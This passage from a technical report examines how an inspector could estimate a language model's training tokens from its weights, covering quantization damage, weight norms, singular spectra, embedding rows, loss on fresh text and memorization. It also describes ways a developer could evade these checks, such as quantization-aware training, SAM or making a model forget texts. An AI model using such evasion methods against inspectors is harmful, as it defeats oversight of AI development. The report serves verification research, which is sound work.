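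The rounded model was still clearly worse than the original. Its loss was 0.22 higher after the first run and 0.17 higher after the longest one. Its average accuracy after the first run was 48.1 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for the original. The result depended on a "teacher", a frozen copy of the original model whose predictions the rounded model learned to match. Without the teacher, ordinary next-token training gave a perplexity of 87.6.

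Other studies also found that a gap remained after quantization-aware training (QAT). *LLM-QAT* (2023) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, 8-bit activations and a 4-bit attention cache scored 1.5 points below full precision on common-sense tasks. *QUASAR* (2026) describes a "loss-floor gap", meaning that QAT ends at a higher loss than full-precision training with the same model and data. QAT seems to work even less well with reinforcement learning. *The Impact of Quantization on Large Reasoning Model Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports worse maths results from quantization-aware reinforcement learning than from rounding after ordinary reinforcement learning.

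Extra training alone does not explain the improvement. *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) compared QAT on small image models with ordinary fine-tuning on the same budget, followed by rounding. The ordinary fine-tuning did not close the gap, and QAT's advantage was largest at low bit widths. However, the best amount of QAT may exceed a light fine-tune. According to *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025), the share of training that should go to QAT grows with the total compute budget. That share is chosen to produce the best possible rounded model, which a developer trying to mislead an inspector does not need.

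Better rounding can also reduce quantization damage without any change to the model. *Attend to Your Own Thoughts* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3 models to three levels, tuning only the rounding settings on 4 million tokens of sample text. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 93.6 to 87.3 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 84.1 to 54.4 percent for Qwen3-1.7B. Earlier ternary models had needed QAT on 10 billion to 4 trillion tokens. An inspector should therefore choose the rounding method and settings, and not accept the developer's quantized version as evidence of low damage.

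### Whether robustness carries over to other kinds of rounding

QAT normally prepares a model for one grid. *PTQ1.61* (2025) notes that the developer must choose the bit width at the start and retrain if it changes, and *WinQ* (2026) makes the same point about the rounding function. If the robustness were this narrow, an inspector could get around it by rounding differently.

Wenshøj and colleagues tested this on two small image classifiers, with 11 million and 5.5 million parameters. They fine-tuned each on a ten-class task, where guessing gives 10 percent accuracy, and then rounded the latent weights to several bit widths.

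| Model | Training | Unrounded accuracy (%) | At 3 bits (%) | At 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 88.5 | 10.3 | 35.6 |
| ResNet-18 | QAT at 3 bits | 16.9 | 85.7 | 17.4 |
| ResNet-18 | QAT at 4 bits | 87.8 | 82.1 | 87.7 |
| Tiny ViT | Ordinary | 96.1 | 11.6 | 21.6 |
| Tiny ViT | QAT at 3 bits | 86.9 | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Tiny ViT | QAT at 4 bits | 95.1 | 59.9 | 95.0 |

ResNet-18 trained at 3 bits is the case an inspector would hope for, because it works at 3 bits and at almost no other precision. But after QAT at 4 bits, both models were also far better at 3 bits than their ordinary versions, and they lost at most one point of accuracy with unrounded weights. Transfer also improved with longer training, so a short QAT run might leave a clearer mismatch. These classifiers are thousands of times smaller than a frontier language model, and accuracy is a cruder measure than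 loss, so the table shows what can happen but doesn't establish how often.

Some methods aim from the start to make a model robust across bit widths. Wenshøj and colleagues replaced rounding in the forward pass with a penalty that made weights move back and forth across the rounding thresholds. With a 3-bit penalty, ResNet-18 scored 84.9 percent at 3 bits, 87.6 at 4 bits and 87.9 unrounded. *WinQ* describes preliminary experiments in which a single language model, trained for 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits together, came fairly close to the results of training separately for each width. A test that changes only the bit width could miss models like these.

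There is less evidence on changes in group size or rounding method. Ganesaraja and colleagues got nearly the same perplexity with groups of 64, 128 and 256 weights, but they retrained the model for each size, so the result does not show whether robustness at one size carries over to another.

In *Jacobian-guided Noise Injection for Quantization Robustness in Large Language Models*, Pandey, Chavan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether gains transfer between quantization methods. They fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter language models with and without random noise in the attention layers, then rounded weights to 4 bits and activations to 8. With GPTQ, the noise lowered Llama 3.2 3B's perplexity from 37.4 to 31.5. With SpinQuant, which rotates the weights before rounding, the noise raised perplexity slightly, from 8.3 to 8.5. The experiment is a poor match for the inspector's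 measurement because it included rounding activations, but it shows that a gain under one method can disappear under another.

Robustness from a flatter minimum is more general, so changing the quantizer would not expose a developer who had used SAM. In Watts and colleagues' 60-million-parameter models, SAM reduced the damage from random Gaussian noise in the weights as well as from 4-bit rounding, and both benefits were largest in the models trained on the most tokens.

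### A test with quantizers chosen after submission

If a model is robust only to particular rounding methods, an inspector can exploit this by choosing the methods after the developer submits the weights. The test needs reference models of similar size and known history, because even ordinary models respond differently to different methods.

1. Record a cryptographic fingerprint of the submitted weights, so that the developer cannot replace them later.
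2. Randomly choose several combinations of bit width, group size, rounding grid and method.
3. Round the submitted model and the reference models with each combination, and measure the rise in loss on the same text.
4. Add random noise to the unrounded weights, equal in size to the error from round-to-nearest in each matrix, and measure the rise in loss again.
5. Compare the pattern of damage across all these measurements with the pattern in the reference models.

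The inspector has to specify each quantizer completely. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) lists the necessary details, including which numbers to round, how to group them, and how to scale and clip them. Group size affects storage because each group has its own scale and offset. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) puts the total at b + 32/g bits per weight for b-bit rounding in groups of g weights. A 4-bit model uses 4.25 bits per weight with groups of 128 and 5 bits with groups of 32. The same study rounds each model to 8 bits to find the noise floor, which would be a useful control here too.

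The large differences between methods that Zhou and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B are normal. Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, rounded six ordinary models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Rounding to 3 bits lowered the models' average accuracy from 64.3 percent to 55.0 with round-to-nearest, 57.6 with GPTQ, 60.3 with AWQ and 62.3 with SignRound V2, which tunes the rounding over many iterations. An inspector who expected every method to do equal damage would wrongly suspect all six models.

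The pattern should stay similar between ordinary models. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found that methods that worked well on one model tended to work well on the others, although many of its tests also rounded activations. Changing only the grid matters even less at 3 bits. In *SHq* (2026), the best grid beat the next best by 0.1 to 0.4 accuracy points on two 8-billion-parameter models, and none of these gaps was statistically significant. A large gap between two 3-bit grids would therefore be unusual.

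The comparison probably works best at 3 and 4 bits. At 2 bits, Jiang and colleagues found that round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ all reduced average accuracy to about 31 percent, too low to reveal much about a model. Changing the sample text also shifted SignRound V2's average by 1.8 points at 2 bits, but shifted no method's average by more than 0.4 points at 3 or 4 bits.

Suppose one combination does half the damage predicted from all the others. Under the fitted law, its estimate of the training tokens would be lower by a factor of about 3.7. The mismatch would suggest that someone had adapted the model to that combination's grid or a similar one. It would not show intent to deceive, since many developers use QAT just to make their models cheaper to run. The inspector should ask whether the declared training history includes QAT, and leave that combination out of the estimate. The remaining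 estimates may still be wrong, because QAT can lower the damage at other bit widths, as it did in the image models, or raise it by making the unrounded weights less stable.

If all the measurements agree, the inspector can rule out only narrow adaptation. SAM or checkpoint averaging could make a model more robust and so reduce the damage everywhere. The model would then pass the test, even though every measurement gave a token estimate that was too low.

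The inspector can make narrow adaptation harder to hide by transforming the weights before rounding. Shuffling the neurons changes which weights share a group, and some rotations mix the weights thoroughly while leaving the unrounded model's outputs unchanged. After a rotation, the weights no longer line up with the grid used in QAT, so any remaining robustness probably comes from a flatter minimum. The noise in step 4 serves the same purpose. The inspector should compare it only with round-to-nearest, because GPTQ is designed to produce errors that do little harm.

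Another clue is where the weights lie between grid levels. In Xu and colleagues' ordinary model, they were spread almost evenly at 3 and 4 bits, while Wenshøj and colleagues found that weights clustered near the rounding thresholds in a ResNet-18 trained with 3-bit QAT. The inspector has to try a grid close to the developer's to see such a cluster.

None of these studies applied the full test to a language model. The most useful experiment would take an open model of known history, apply QAT using less than 1 percent of its pretraining compute, and measure the damage on grids it was not trained for. It should also include versions trained for several grids at once and versions fine-tuned with SAM after the learning rate had decayed, since these are most likely to pass.

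## Estimating training tokens from weight statistics

An inspector can calculate the norm of each weight matrix, the shape of its singular spectrum and the length of each row of the embedding table directly from the file. Measuring quantization damage, by contrast, requires running the model on text, and the result depends on the rounding method. All three statistics change during training, but they also depend on the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and architecture.

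### Weight decay pulls norms towards an equilibrium

Training starts from small random weights and moves them away, so a larger norm might seem to indicate longer training. Weight decay breaks this link. At each step, AdamW multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and adds an update based on the gradient. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, treated these updates as random steps, which are perpendicular to the weights on average. For a group of C weights, this gives:

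new squared norm = (1 − ηλ)² × old squared norm + η²C

Decay removes a fixed proportion of the squared norm, while the updates add a fixed amount. A small matrix therefore grows and a large one shrinks until the two effects balance:

equilibrium norm ≈ √(ηC ÷ 2λ)

The number of steps does not appear in this formula. At a constant learning rate, the gap between the squared norm and its equilibrium shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 1/(2ηλ) steps. After several such periods, the norm provides almost no information about how long training lasted. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) derives the same exponential approach, but notes that gradients change too fast early in training for the formula to predict the norm accurately. According to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025), layers trained with AdamW settle at the same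 ratio of gradient norm to weight norm, but the argument for this fails for the original Adam.

Experiments on language models also indicate that the recipe sets the norm. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) reports that √(η/λ) mainly determines the overall size of a matrix's singular values and hardly affects the shape of the spectrum. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) compares two runs with the same product of learning rate and weight decay. Their training losses were nearly identical, but in one layer the attention query and key matrices had roughly twice the norm in the run with the higher learning rate.

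The equilibrium also moves when the learning rate changes. In a 1.2-billion-parameter run in the same paper, norms rose quickly during warmup and fell as the learning rate decayed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model trained with a variant of this kind of optimizer, describes training as continuous adaptation to a moving target.

### Why one norm can fit two training lengths

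*Diffract* (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, 2026) measured norms in 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models trained on 20 billion, 100 billion, 400 billion and 4 trillion tokens. Both the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value peaked at around 100 billion tokens. A norm below the peak could therefore come from a short run or a long one.

The random-step formula reproduces this peak. The table shows the formula's results for the settings Borodin and colleagues report for their own runs: a peak learning rate of 0.0004 that falls to a tenth of that value along a cosine curve, a weight decay of 0.1, and about 2.1 million tokens per step. The calculation uses an assumed initial root-mean-square (RMS) weight size of 0.02, a common choice. The 300-billion-token row is hypothetical.

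| Training tokens | Steps | Share of initial squared norm remaining (%) | Predicted final RMS weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 9,500 | 66 | 0.027 |
| 100 billion | 47,700 | 12 | 0.033 |
| 300 billion | 143,000 | 0.2 | 0.027 |
| 400 billion | 190,700 | 0.02 | 0.025 |

The weights have too little time to grow in the shortest run, while the longest runs give them time to shrink again as the learning rate falls. The calculation uses no information about the data or about what the model learned, so the peak at 100 billion tokens may result only from the training settings. It would be at a different token count if the learning rate or batch size were different.

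The 70-billion-parameter model in the running example would be well past the peak. With a peak learning rate of 0.0001, the same weight decay and batches of 16 million tokens, the gap between the norm and its equilibrium shrinks by a factor of e every 800 billion tokens. Under a cosine schedule, the formula predicts a final norm about 18 percent lower after 30 trillion tokens than after 15 trillion, because the weights follow the falling equilibrium more closely when training is longer. But raising the weight decay by 50 percent would lower the equilibrium norm by the same 18 percent. With a warmup–stable–decay schedule and a final decay of fixed length, the two runs would end with almost the same norm.

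Ordinary fine-tuning hardly affects the norm. A supervised stage with a perpendicular displacement of 0.15 raises it by 1.1 percent, which gives an inferred-token shift of 0.96 in this example. Weight decay during fine-tuning also has little effect, since 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 would shrink the weights by 0.5 percent. Uncertainty about the original recipe is much larger than either effect.

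### From random spectra to heavy tails

Dividing a matrix by its norm removes its overall size and leaves the shape of its singular spectrum. The usual reference point is the spectrum of a random matrix, which the Marchenko–Pastur law describes. Take a large matrix with N rows and M columns, where Q = N/M is at least 1, filled with independent random numbers of variance σ². Square its singular values and divide them by N. The results fall between two edges:

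x₋ = σ²(1 − 1/√Q)² and x₊ = σ²(1 + 1/√Q)²

Between the edges, the density at x is:

Q × √((x₊ − x)(x − x₋)) ÷ (2πσ²x)

For a square 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest singular value is close to 2 × 0.02 × √4,096, or 2.56. Singular values clearly above this edge indicate that training has added structure. To find the edge for a trained matrix, Borodin and colleagues first shuffle its entries, which keeps the same weights but destroys their arrangement.

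Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, found that small, old networks stay close to this law. In one layer of LeNet5, a digit-recognition network from 1998, most of the values fitted the law and a few stood out above the edge. In AlexNet, a larger image network from 2012, no choice of σ gave a good fit. Its spectrum had a heavy tail, where the density falls roughly as a power law, x^(−α). Doubling x divides the density by 4 if α is 2 and by 16 if α is 4, so a smaller α means very large values are more common.

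In their theory, a weight matrix passes through phases during training, from nearly random, to a random bulk with a few outliers, to a fully heavy tail. They regard heavy tails as a sign of a well-trained network, and later work has used a low α to predict model quality without test data. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) provides some evidence that weight statistics can do this in controlled conditions. Across its collection of 120,000 small image networks, simple weight statistics predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.98. Building a comparable collection of 70-billion-parameter models would be impractical for an inspector.

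Outside such a collection, α is hard to interpret because it depends on more than training length. Martin and Mahoney moved a small version of AlexNet through all the phases just by reducing the batch size from 500 to 2. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney, 2025) traces heavy tails to three independent factors: correlations in the data, a lower "temperature" (less randomness in the optimization), and less random eigenvectors. Different combinations of these could produce the same α.

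A lower α can even accompany a worse model. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained 3.78-billion-parameter models on 118 million tokens. One version used standard normalization layers, and the other replaced them with a function that limits the size of activations. The version without normalization layers had a lower average α (4.04 against 5.44), and more of its layers fitted a power law (92 percent against 63 percent), but its validation loss was 27.9 percent higher. Both models had the same amount of training, so an inspector who inferred training length from α would have mistaken a difference in architecture for a difference in training. However, both were trained on only 0.03 tokens per parameter, far fewer than any normal released model.

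### Whether spectral shape keeps changing

Even with a known architecture and recipe, the shape of the spectrum helps estimate training tokens only if it keeps changing late in training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Stability of Singular Distribution*, found that it settles early. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models with 124 million to 2 billion parameters and divided each matrix's singular values by their sum to isolate the shape. In the run they describe in most detail, the shape changed by up to about 0.01 per step during the first 1,000 steps, then by about 0.0001, while the weights kept moving for the rest of training. The shape settled at about the time the loss stopped falling quickly. If it stayed fixed from then on, it could not be used to tell a model trained on 15 trillion tokens from one trained on 30 trillion.

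Their other main measure, the cosine similarity between the current and final lists of singular values, is a weak test of this because two sorted lists of positive numbers usually have a fairly high cosine similarity. For example, a matrix with all its singular values equal has a cosine of 0.85 with a random square matrix, even though their spectra have completely different shapes. The cosine could therefore stay near 1 while a few parts of the spectrum slowly change, and small changes per step can add up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

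The training recipe also affects how fast the shape changes. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that the change per step fell sharply when they cut the learning rate and stayed higher with weight decay than without it. The change per step with the Muon optimizer was about a tenth of that with Adam.

Borodin and colleagues examined individual attention heads, the blocks of the attention matrices that work in parallel, over much longer training. They found that the details of the heads' spectra do keep changing. After 20 billion tokens, the spectra had begun to form the power-law tail that heavy-tail theory predicts. From 100 billion tokens on, they developed outliers and several narrow peaks, which fit neither a power law nor the Marchenko–Pastur law. The team saw the same complexity in 7- and 13-billion-parameter models after 4 and 5 trillion tokens. Feed-forward matrices stayed closer to a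 power law, but the fit got worse as training continued.

This suggests using the misfit as a signature of training length. A standard measure of misfit is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted curve. In these models, this distance grew with training, whereas the norm rose and then fell. But the evidence comes from one model family, one optimizer and only a few training lengths, and the 400-billion-token run repeated the 100-billion-token dataset. Nobody has fitted a curve that would convert the misfit into a number of tokens.

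### Embedding rows and token frequency

The embedding table has one row for each token in the vocabulary. In a model with separate input and output tables, a training step gives an input row a gradient only if its token appears in the batch. If the token never appears, the row keeps its initial value, or shrinks towards zero if the developer applies weight decay to the table. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) used this to find tokens that models had barely seen. In OLMo v1.7 7B, whose training data is public, its indicators correlated strongly with how often each token appeared, across ten orders of magnitude.

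Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, turned this into a way to estimate token frequencies in four recent open models. It works as follows:

1. Find rows that no text can use. Qwen3.8-27B has 243 padding rows, which its developer added to round up the size of the table. Their median length is 0.228, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens, and gives a zero point.
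2. Estimate how common each ordinary token is. The team counted tokens in 540 MB of public text from 33 languages and weighted the results by an assumed training mixture.
3. Plot row length against frequency to get a calibration curve for that model.
4. Find the frequency on the curve that matches the length of any other row.

They applied this to the tokens that stand for single bytes, which the tokenizer uses for characters that have no token of their own. Thirteen of the 128 byte values outside ASCII, the code for basic English text, cannot occur in validly encoded text. In all four models, the rows for those thirteen values looked untrained, and the other 115 looked trained.

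For the non-ASCII bytes that do occur, the frequency implied by the row lengths was within a factor of 4 of the text count for Qwen3.8-27B, and within 12 percent for MiniMax-M3.1-Flash. For Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM5-2B, it was 50 to 60 times too low because of a fold in the calibration curve. In Qwen3.8-27B, row length rises with frequency until a token makes up about one in 10,000 of the text, then falls slightly. In the two models with poor estimates, the fold comes at about one in 100,000, and the byte tokens are more frequent than that. MiniMax-M3.1-Flash has no visible fold. The two Qwen models share a vocabulary, but their curves fold at different frequencies, so a curve from one model cannot safely calibrate another.

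The curve of row length against frequency is also very flat. In Qwen3.8-27B, median row length rises from 0.78 to 1.11 while frequency increases 30,000-fold. Length therefore grows roughly as the 29th root of frequency, so a 1 percent error in length changes the inferred frequency by about a third.

### Whether row lengths can give a total

These estimates give only a token's share of the training text. Converting that share into a count requires the total number of training tokens, which is what the inspector wants to know. Qwen's developer has not published a total for Qwen3.8, so Zhang, Tong and colleagues scaled their estimates using the 36 trillion tokens reported for the earlier Qwen3.

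An inspector could try to estimate the total number of training tokens, D, from the rarest tokens in the vocabulary. If a token makes up a share p of the training text, the chance that it never appears in D tokens is about e^(−pD), which falls to 5 percent when D reaches 3/p. An untrained row for a token of known frequency therefore puts a rough upper limit on D. To separate 15 trillion tokens from 30 trillion, the inspector would need tokens with a share of between one and two in 10 trillion. The public sample gives shares only down to about one in 10 million, and the developer's filtering of the data would make any outside estimate unreliable for tokens as rare as the inspector needs.

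Comparing row lengths with those of reference models would require great precision. On the Qwen3.8-27B curve, doubling a token's frequency lengthens its row by only 2.4 percent. If doubling the whole training run had a similar effect, small differences in recipe would hide it.

The untrained rows may hold more information about the total. If the developer applied AdamW's weight decay to a separate input table, each step multiplied those rows by 1 − ηλ and did nothing else to them. Their final length is then:

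final length ≈ initial length × e^(−λ × sum of the learning rates over all steps)

Unlike the norm of a trained matrix, which reaches an equilibrium above zero, the length of these rows keeps shrinking toward zero. With the settings assumed in the running example, the rows would shrink to 0.6 percent of their initial length after 15 trillion tokens. After 30 trillion, they would be about 170 times shorter than that. A light fine-tune at a low learning rate would barely affect them.

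This calculation is untested. The inspector would need to know the initial length, the learning-rate schedule, the weight decay and the batch size. Many developers also exempt embeddings from weight decay, as the OLMo 2 recipe in *Diffract* does, and then the rows do not shrink. The padding rows of the two Qwen models could be short because they shrank or because they started short.

### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place

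The four models in the embedding study were released versions, and their weights reflected both pretraining and post-training. The differences between trained and untrained rows therefore remained after post-training, though the study could not separate the effects of the two stages.

More direct evidence on spectra comes from Borodin and colleagues, who continued pretraining 1- and 7-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens of maths, instructions, code or general text. The models had originally been trained on 4 trillion tokens, so the additional 0.5 percent counts as light fine-tuning here. The singular values barely changed, but the singular vectors rotated, especially near the peaks in the spectrum. Qwen2.5-Math, whose singular values changed irregularly in He and Cao's comparison, had far more specialist training than these models.

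They then replaced the singular values of a maths-adapted model with those from before the adaptation, keeping the new singular vectors. Accuracy on school maths problems did not change. This shows that the model's new ability did not depend on the changes in its singular values, but those changes were small, and larger ones might still affect accuracy.

In another test, the team randomly reassigned a single model's singular values among its singular vectors. Shuffling the whole spectrum reduced quality almost to zero, even though the singular values themselves were unchanged. Shuffling only the bulk, which contains the weaker directions, caused no significant loss, so the strengths of individual bulk directions can change considerably without much effect on quality.

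LoRA updates are less uniform. Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and SmolLM2 1.7B on two datasets, then calculated the standard deviation of the update for each of seven types of matrix. The resulting profiles were nearly identical for the two models but differed between datasets. A second statistic, which groups matrices by their strongest singular values, matched the base model on both datasets. Each run made one pass over its dataset, so the number of training steps may explain part of the difference between profiles. The study measured only the update, and merging an update of ordinary size into the base weights would hardly change their overall standard deviation.

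### Why stability is weak evidence against tampering

A statistic can survive ordinary fine-tuning either because changing it would damage the model's performance or because the training data doesn't push the optimizer to change it. Honest fine-tunes look the same in both cases, but only the first offers protection against a developer who deliberately tries to alter the statistic.

For several of these statistics, the second reason seems more likely. Kosson and colleagues explain that when a normalization layer follows a set of weights, their overall size may have no effect on the network's output. The norm of such a matrix then need not reflect what the model can do. The bulk-shuffling result suggests that the weaker directions of the spectrum are similarly free to change, though nobody has tested how far the shape of the whole spectrum can change before performance suffers. By Mirsky's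 inequality, any change in the spectrum still requires at least as large a displacement of the weights, but an inspector can measure that displacement only with a trustworthy base checkpoint.

The zero point for the embedding method is even less protected, because ordinary text never uses the padding rows, so changing them would not affect how the model reads it. Developers sometimes alter such rows for innocent reasons. In MiniCPM5-2B, the unused rows are exactly zero, while the rows for its thirteen impossible bytes have lengths of 0.03 to 0.33. In Qwen3.8-27B, the untrained rows in both sets have almost the same length. An inspector should compare the two sets before using either as a zero point, and ask the developer to explain any mismatch.

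## Estimating training tokens from loss on ordinary text

Pretraining lowers a model's loss on text, so an inspector could measure the loss and calculate how many training tokens it would take to reach it. Researchers have studied how training tokens affect loss much more thoroughly than how they affect weight norms or spectra. However, loss falls very slowly once a model has trained on trillions of tokens, and ordinary post-training can raise it by far more than the last half of pretraining lowered it.

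### Scoring the model on fresh text

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Collect several million tokens of web pages, code and other typical pretraining text, all published after the developer submitted the weights.
2. Run the model over this text and record its loss on every token. This list is the loss profile.
3. Add up the losses and divide by the length of the text in bytes, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable.
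4. Do the same for reference models with known histories, fit a curve that links loss to N and D, and solve it for D.
5. Compare the loss profile with those of reference models trained on known numbers of tokens.

Ivanov carried out much of the first three steps in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). He scored the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on text newer than any model's training data. Results on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix correlated strongly, but those on single datasets did not always agree as closely, so an inspector should use several datasets.

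The text has to be long because the loss varies widely from token to token. If its standard deviation is 2.5, a plausible but assumed figure, the average over 51,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.011. That is nearly as large as the difference in loss between training on 15 trillion and 30 trillion tokens in the running example.

### Small errors near the floor

The best-known formula comes from DeepMind's 2022 study of how to divide compute between model size and data, which produced the Chinchilla model:

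L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

Here L is the average loss per token. The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The N term shrinks as the model grows, and the D term shrinks with more training. According to the textbook chapter *Scaling Laws*, developers plan large runs by fitting such a curve to small models and extrapolating it to the flagship model.

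For a 70-billion-parameter model, the N term is 0.083, so no amount of training can bring the loss below about 1.773. The formula gives a loss of 1.8575 after 15 trillion tokens and 1.8427 after 30 trillion. Doubling the number of tokens lowers the loss by only 0.0148, or 0.8 percent.

Solving for D raises the gap between the measured loss and this floor to the power 1/0.28, or about 3.6:

inferred-token shift = (gap before fine-tuning ÷ gap after)^3.6

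The table applies this to the model trained on 30 trillion tokens.

| Change in measured loss | Inferred training tokens | Inferred-token shift |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 101 trillion | 3.4 |
| −0.01 | 52 trillion | 1.7 |
| 0 | 30 trillion | 1 |
| +0.01 | 19 trillion | 0.62 |
| +0.02 | 12 trillion | 0.40 |
| +0.05 | 4.3 trillion | 0.14 |

If the measured loss is 0.07 too low, the formula has no solution at all.

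Uncertainty about the curve itself causes even larger errors. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI refitted the formula to data it had recovered from one of the Chinchilla study's charts, and got a floor of 1.82 and a steeper D term. On the refitted curve, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has a loss of 1.930. On the original curve, the same loss corresponds to 1.6 trillion tokens. Although the two curves were fitted to largely the same experiments, their estimates differ by a factor of about nine, partly because both extrapolate from runs of at most about 500 billion tokens.

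An inspector would avoid some of this error by fitting a new curve to modern reference models, but that curve would still be flat late in training. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking et al., 2026) tracked OLMo 2 7B's loss on web text and found that it levelled off late in pretraining. The model's internal representations were still changing at that point, gradually discarding information about the input that did not help predict the output. Late in training, this compression might indicate the token count better than loss does. However, the same study found that models from several families all end up close to the theoretical optimum, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

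### Tokenizers, data and teachers

Loss per token depends on how the tokenizer splits the text. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* counts 681 tokens in one code file with the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and 1,178 with Anthropic's newest tokenizer. If two models using these tokenizers gave the whole file the same probability, and the first had a loss of 1.0 per token, the second would have a loss of 0.58. Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes this difference. D, the number of training tokens, still depends on the tokenizer, because 15 trillion tokens from one tokenizer may cover much more text than 15 trillion from another.

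Loss also depends on the kind of text a model was trained on. A model trained mostly on clean, well-edited text will predict similar text better than a model trained on the same amount of unfiltered web pages. The mix of subjects in the training data also affects loss, so the inspector needs reference models trained on data similar to the inspected model's.

Contamination is easier to prevent, by testing on text published after the model was submitted. A developer who trained on the test text, even accidentally, would get a misleadingly low loss. But new text mentions recent events, which a model with older training data will predict worse however long it trained. The reference models should therefore have cutoff dates similar to the tested model's.

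Distillation is harder to correct for. The model learns to match a stronger "teacher" model's full set of probabilities for each token, which gives it more information than the one token that came next. In Ganesaraja and colleagues' repair of a heavily rounded model, using a teacher lowered the final loss by 1.4. This was a repair, not a full pretraining run, but it suggests that a distilled model could reach a low loss with relatively few tokens of its own, which would lead the inspector to overestimate D.

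### What the loss on each token adds

The average loss includes both tokens that the model learned to predict early in training and tokens on which it is still improving. Common words and basic grammar are in the first group because they appear billions of times in the training data, so the loss on them reveals little about the last 15 trillion tokens.

Some general features of a model's predictions also settle early. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits* (2026), Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri sorted the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token and found that they fell almost in a straight line against the logarithm of their rank. In two Pythia models, the typical shape was clearly in place by step 512 of 143,000, after 0.4 percent of training, so an inspector probably can't use it to distinguish one long run from another.

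Rare facts should be more informative. Suppose a fact appears on average once in every 10 trillion tokens. The chance that a model never saw it is e^(−1.5), or 22 percent, after 15 trillion tokens and e^(−3), or 5 percent, after 30 trillion. This is a much larger difference than the 0.8 percent change in average loss. But a model may need to see a fact many times before learning it, and the inspector would need to know how often each fact appears in training data that the developer may not disclose.

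Comparing loss profiles does not require knowing these frequencies. The inspector subtracts a reference model's loss from the submitted model's loss on each token, which removes much of the variation caused by some text being harder to predict. The inspector then looks for the training length whose reference profile is most similar. Intermediate checkpoints make poor references because their learning rate is still high, and loss usually drops as the rate falls. A finished model could therefore resemble a checkpoint from much later in a longer run. It would be better to branch off shorter runs and lower the learning rate at the end of each, as Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues did in their quantization experiments.

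### Memory for famous books

Models partly memorize texts that appear many times in their training data. Nikolić used this to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026). He gave each model short fragments from 37 famous works, including *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, and asked for the next word. The fragments were between 4 and 24 tokens long. He then combined the accuracies into a single score z, the weighted sum that best separates the models, and fitted this curve to 19 dense open-weight models:

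parameters in billions = 41.2 × e^(0.62 × z)

Nikolić estimated the size of each of 19 models from the other 18, and every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. For each of 16 mixture-of-experts models, his lower bound was either half its estimated size or the size of the largest dense model it clearly outperformed, whichever was larger. All 16 bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11 to 86 percent of the true size. His lower bound for Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, was 433 billion parameters.

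An inspector with the weights already knows N and would want to use the same test to estimate D. Nikolić's results are discouraging. His method assumes that model size affects memory for famous texts much more than training length and other factors do, and the good fit across developers with different recipes supports that assumption. The assumption is also plausible because any large training set contains many copies of these works. Obscure texts might work better, but the inspector would again need to know how often the model saw them.

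The method also assumes that developers do not try to evade it. Nikolić warns that heavy specialisation, or deliberately making a model forget these works, would lower the estimate.

### Memory for the order of training

Models also retain text from late in training better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang et al., 2025) uses this to test whether one model descends from another. It measures the probability a model assigns to each of a sample of the suspected parent's training examples, then correlates these probabilities with the order of the examples in the parent's training. Developers normally shuffle their data, so the correlation should be zero for an unrelated model.

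The correlation in descendants was usually between 0.001 and 0.1, which is tiny but easy to detect with enough text. Subtracting a reference model's predictions cut the amount of text needed about tenfold. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. For all but six, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about 1 in 100 million.

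The test also revealed an error in a documented training history. According to its documentation, one Pythia model was trained on a version of the dataset without duplicates, but the order of the text it had memorized matched the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60). The error was presumably innocent, but an inspector would want to detect false statements of this kind.

The trace fades slowly as training continues. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of one OLMo model's first pass through its data after 544 billion more tokens of training, using 64 million tokens of text. In another OLMo model, after 2.3 trillion more tokens of training, they got a weaker result using 256 million tokens of text.

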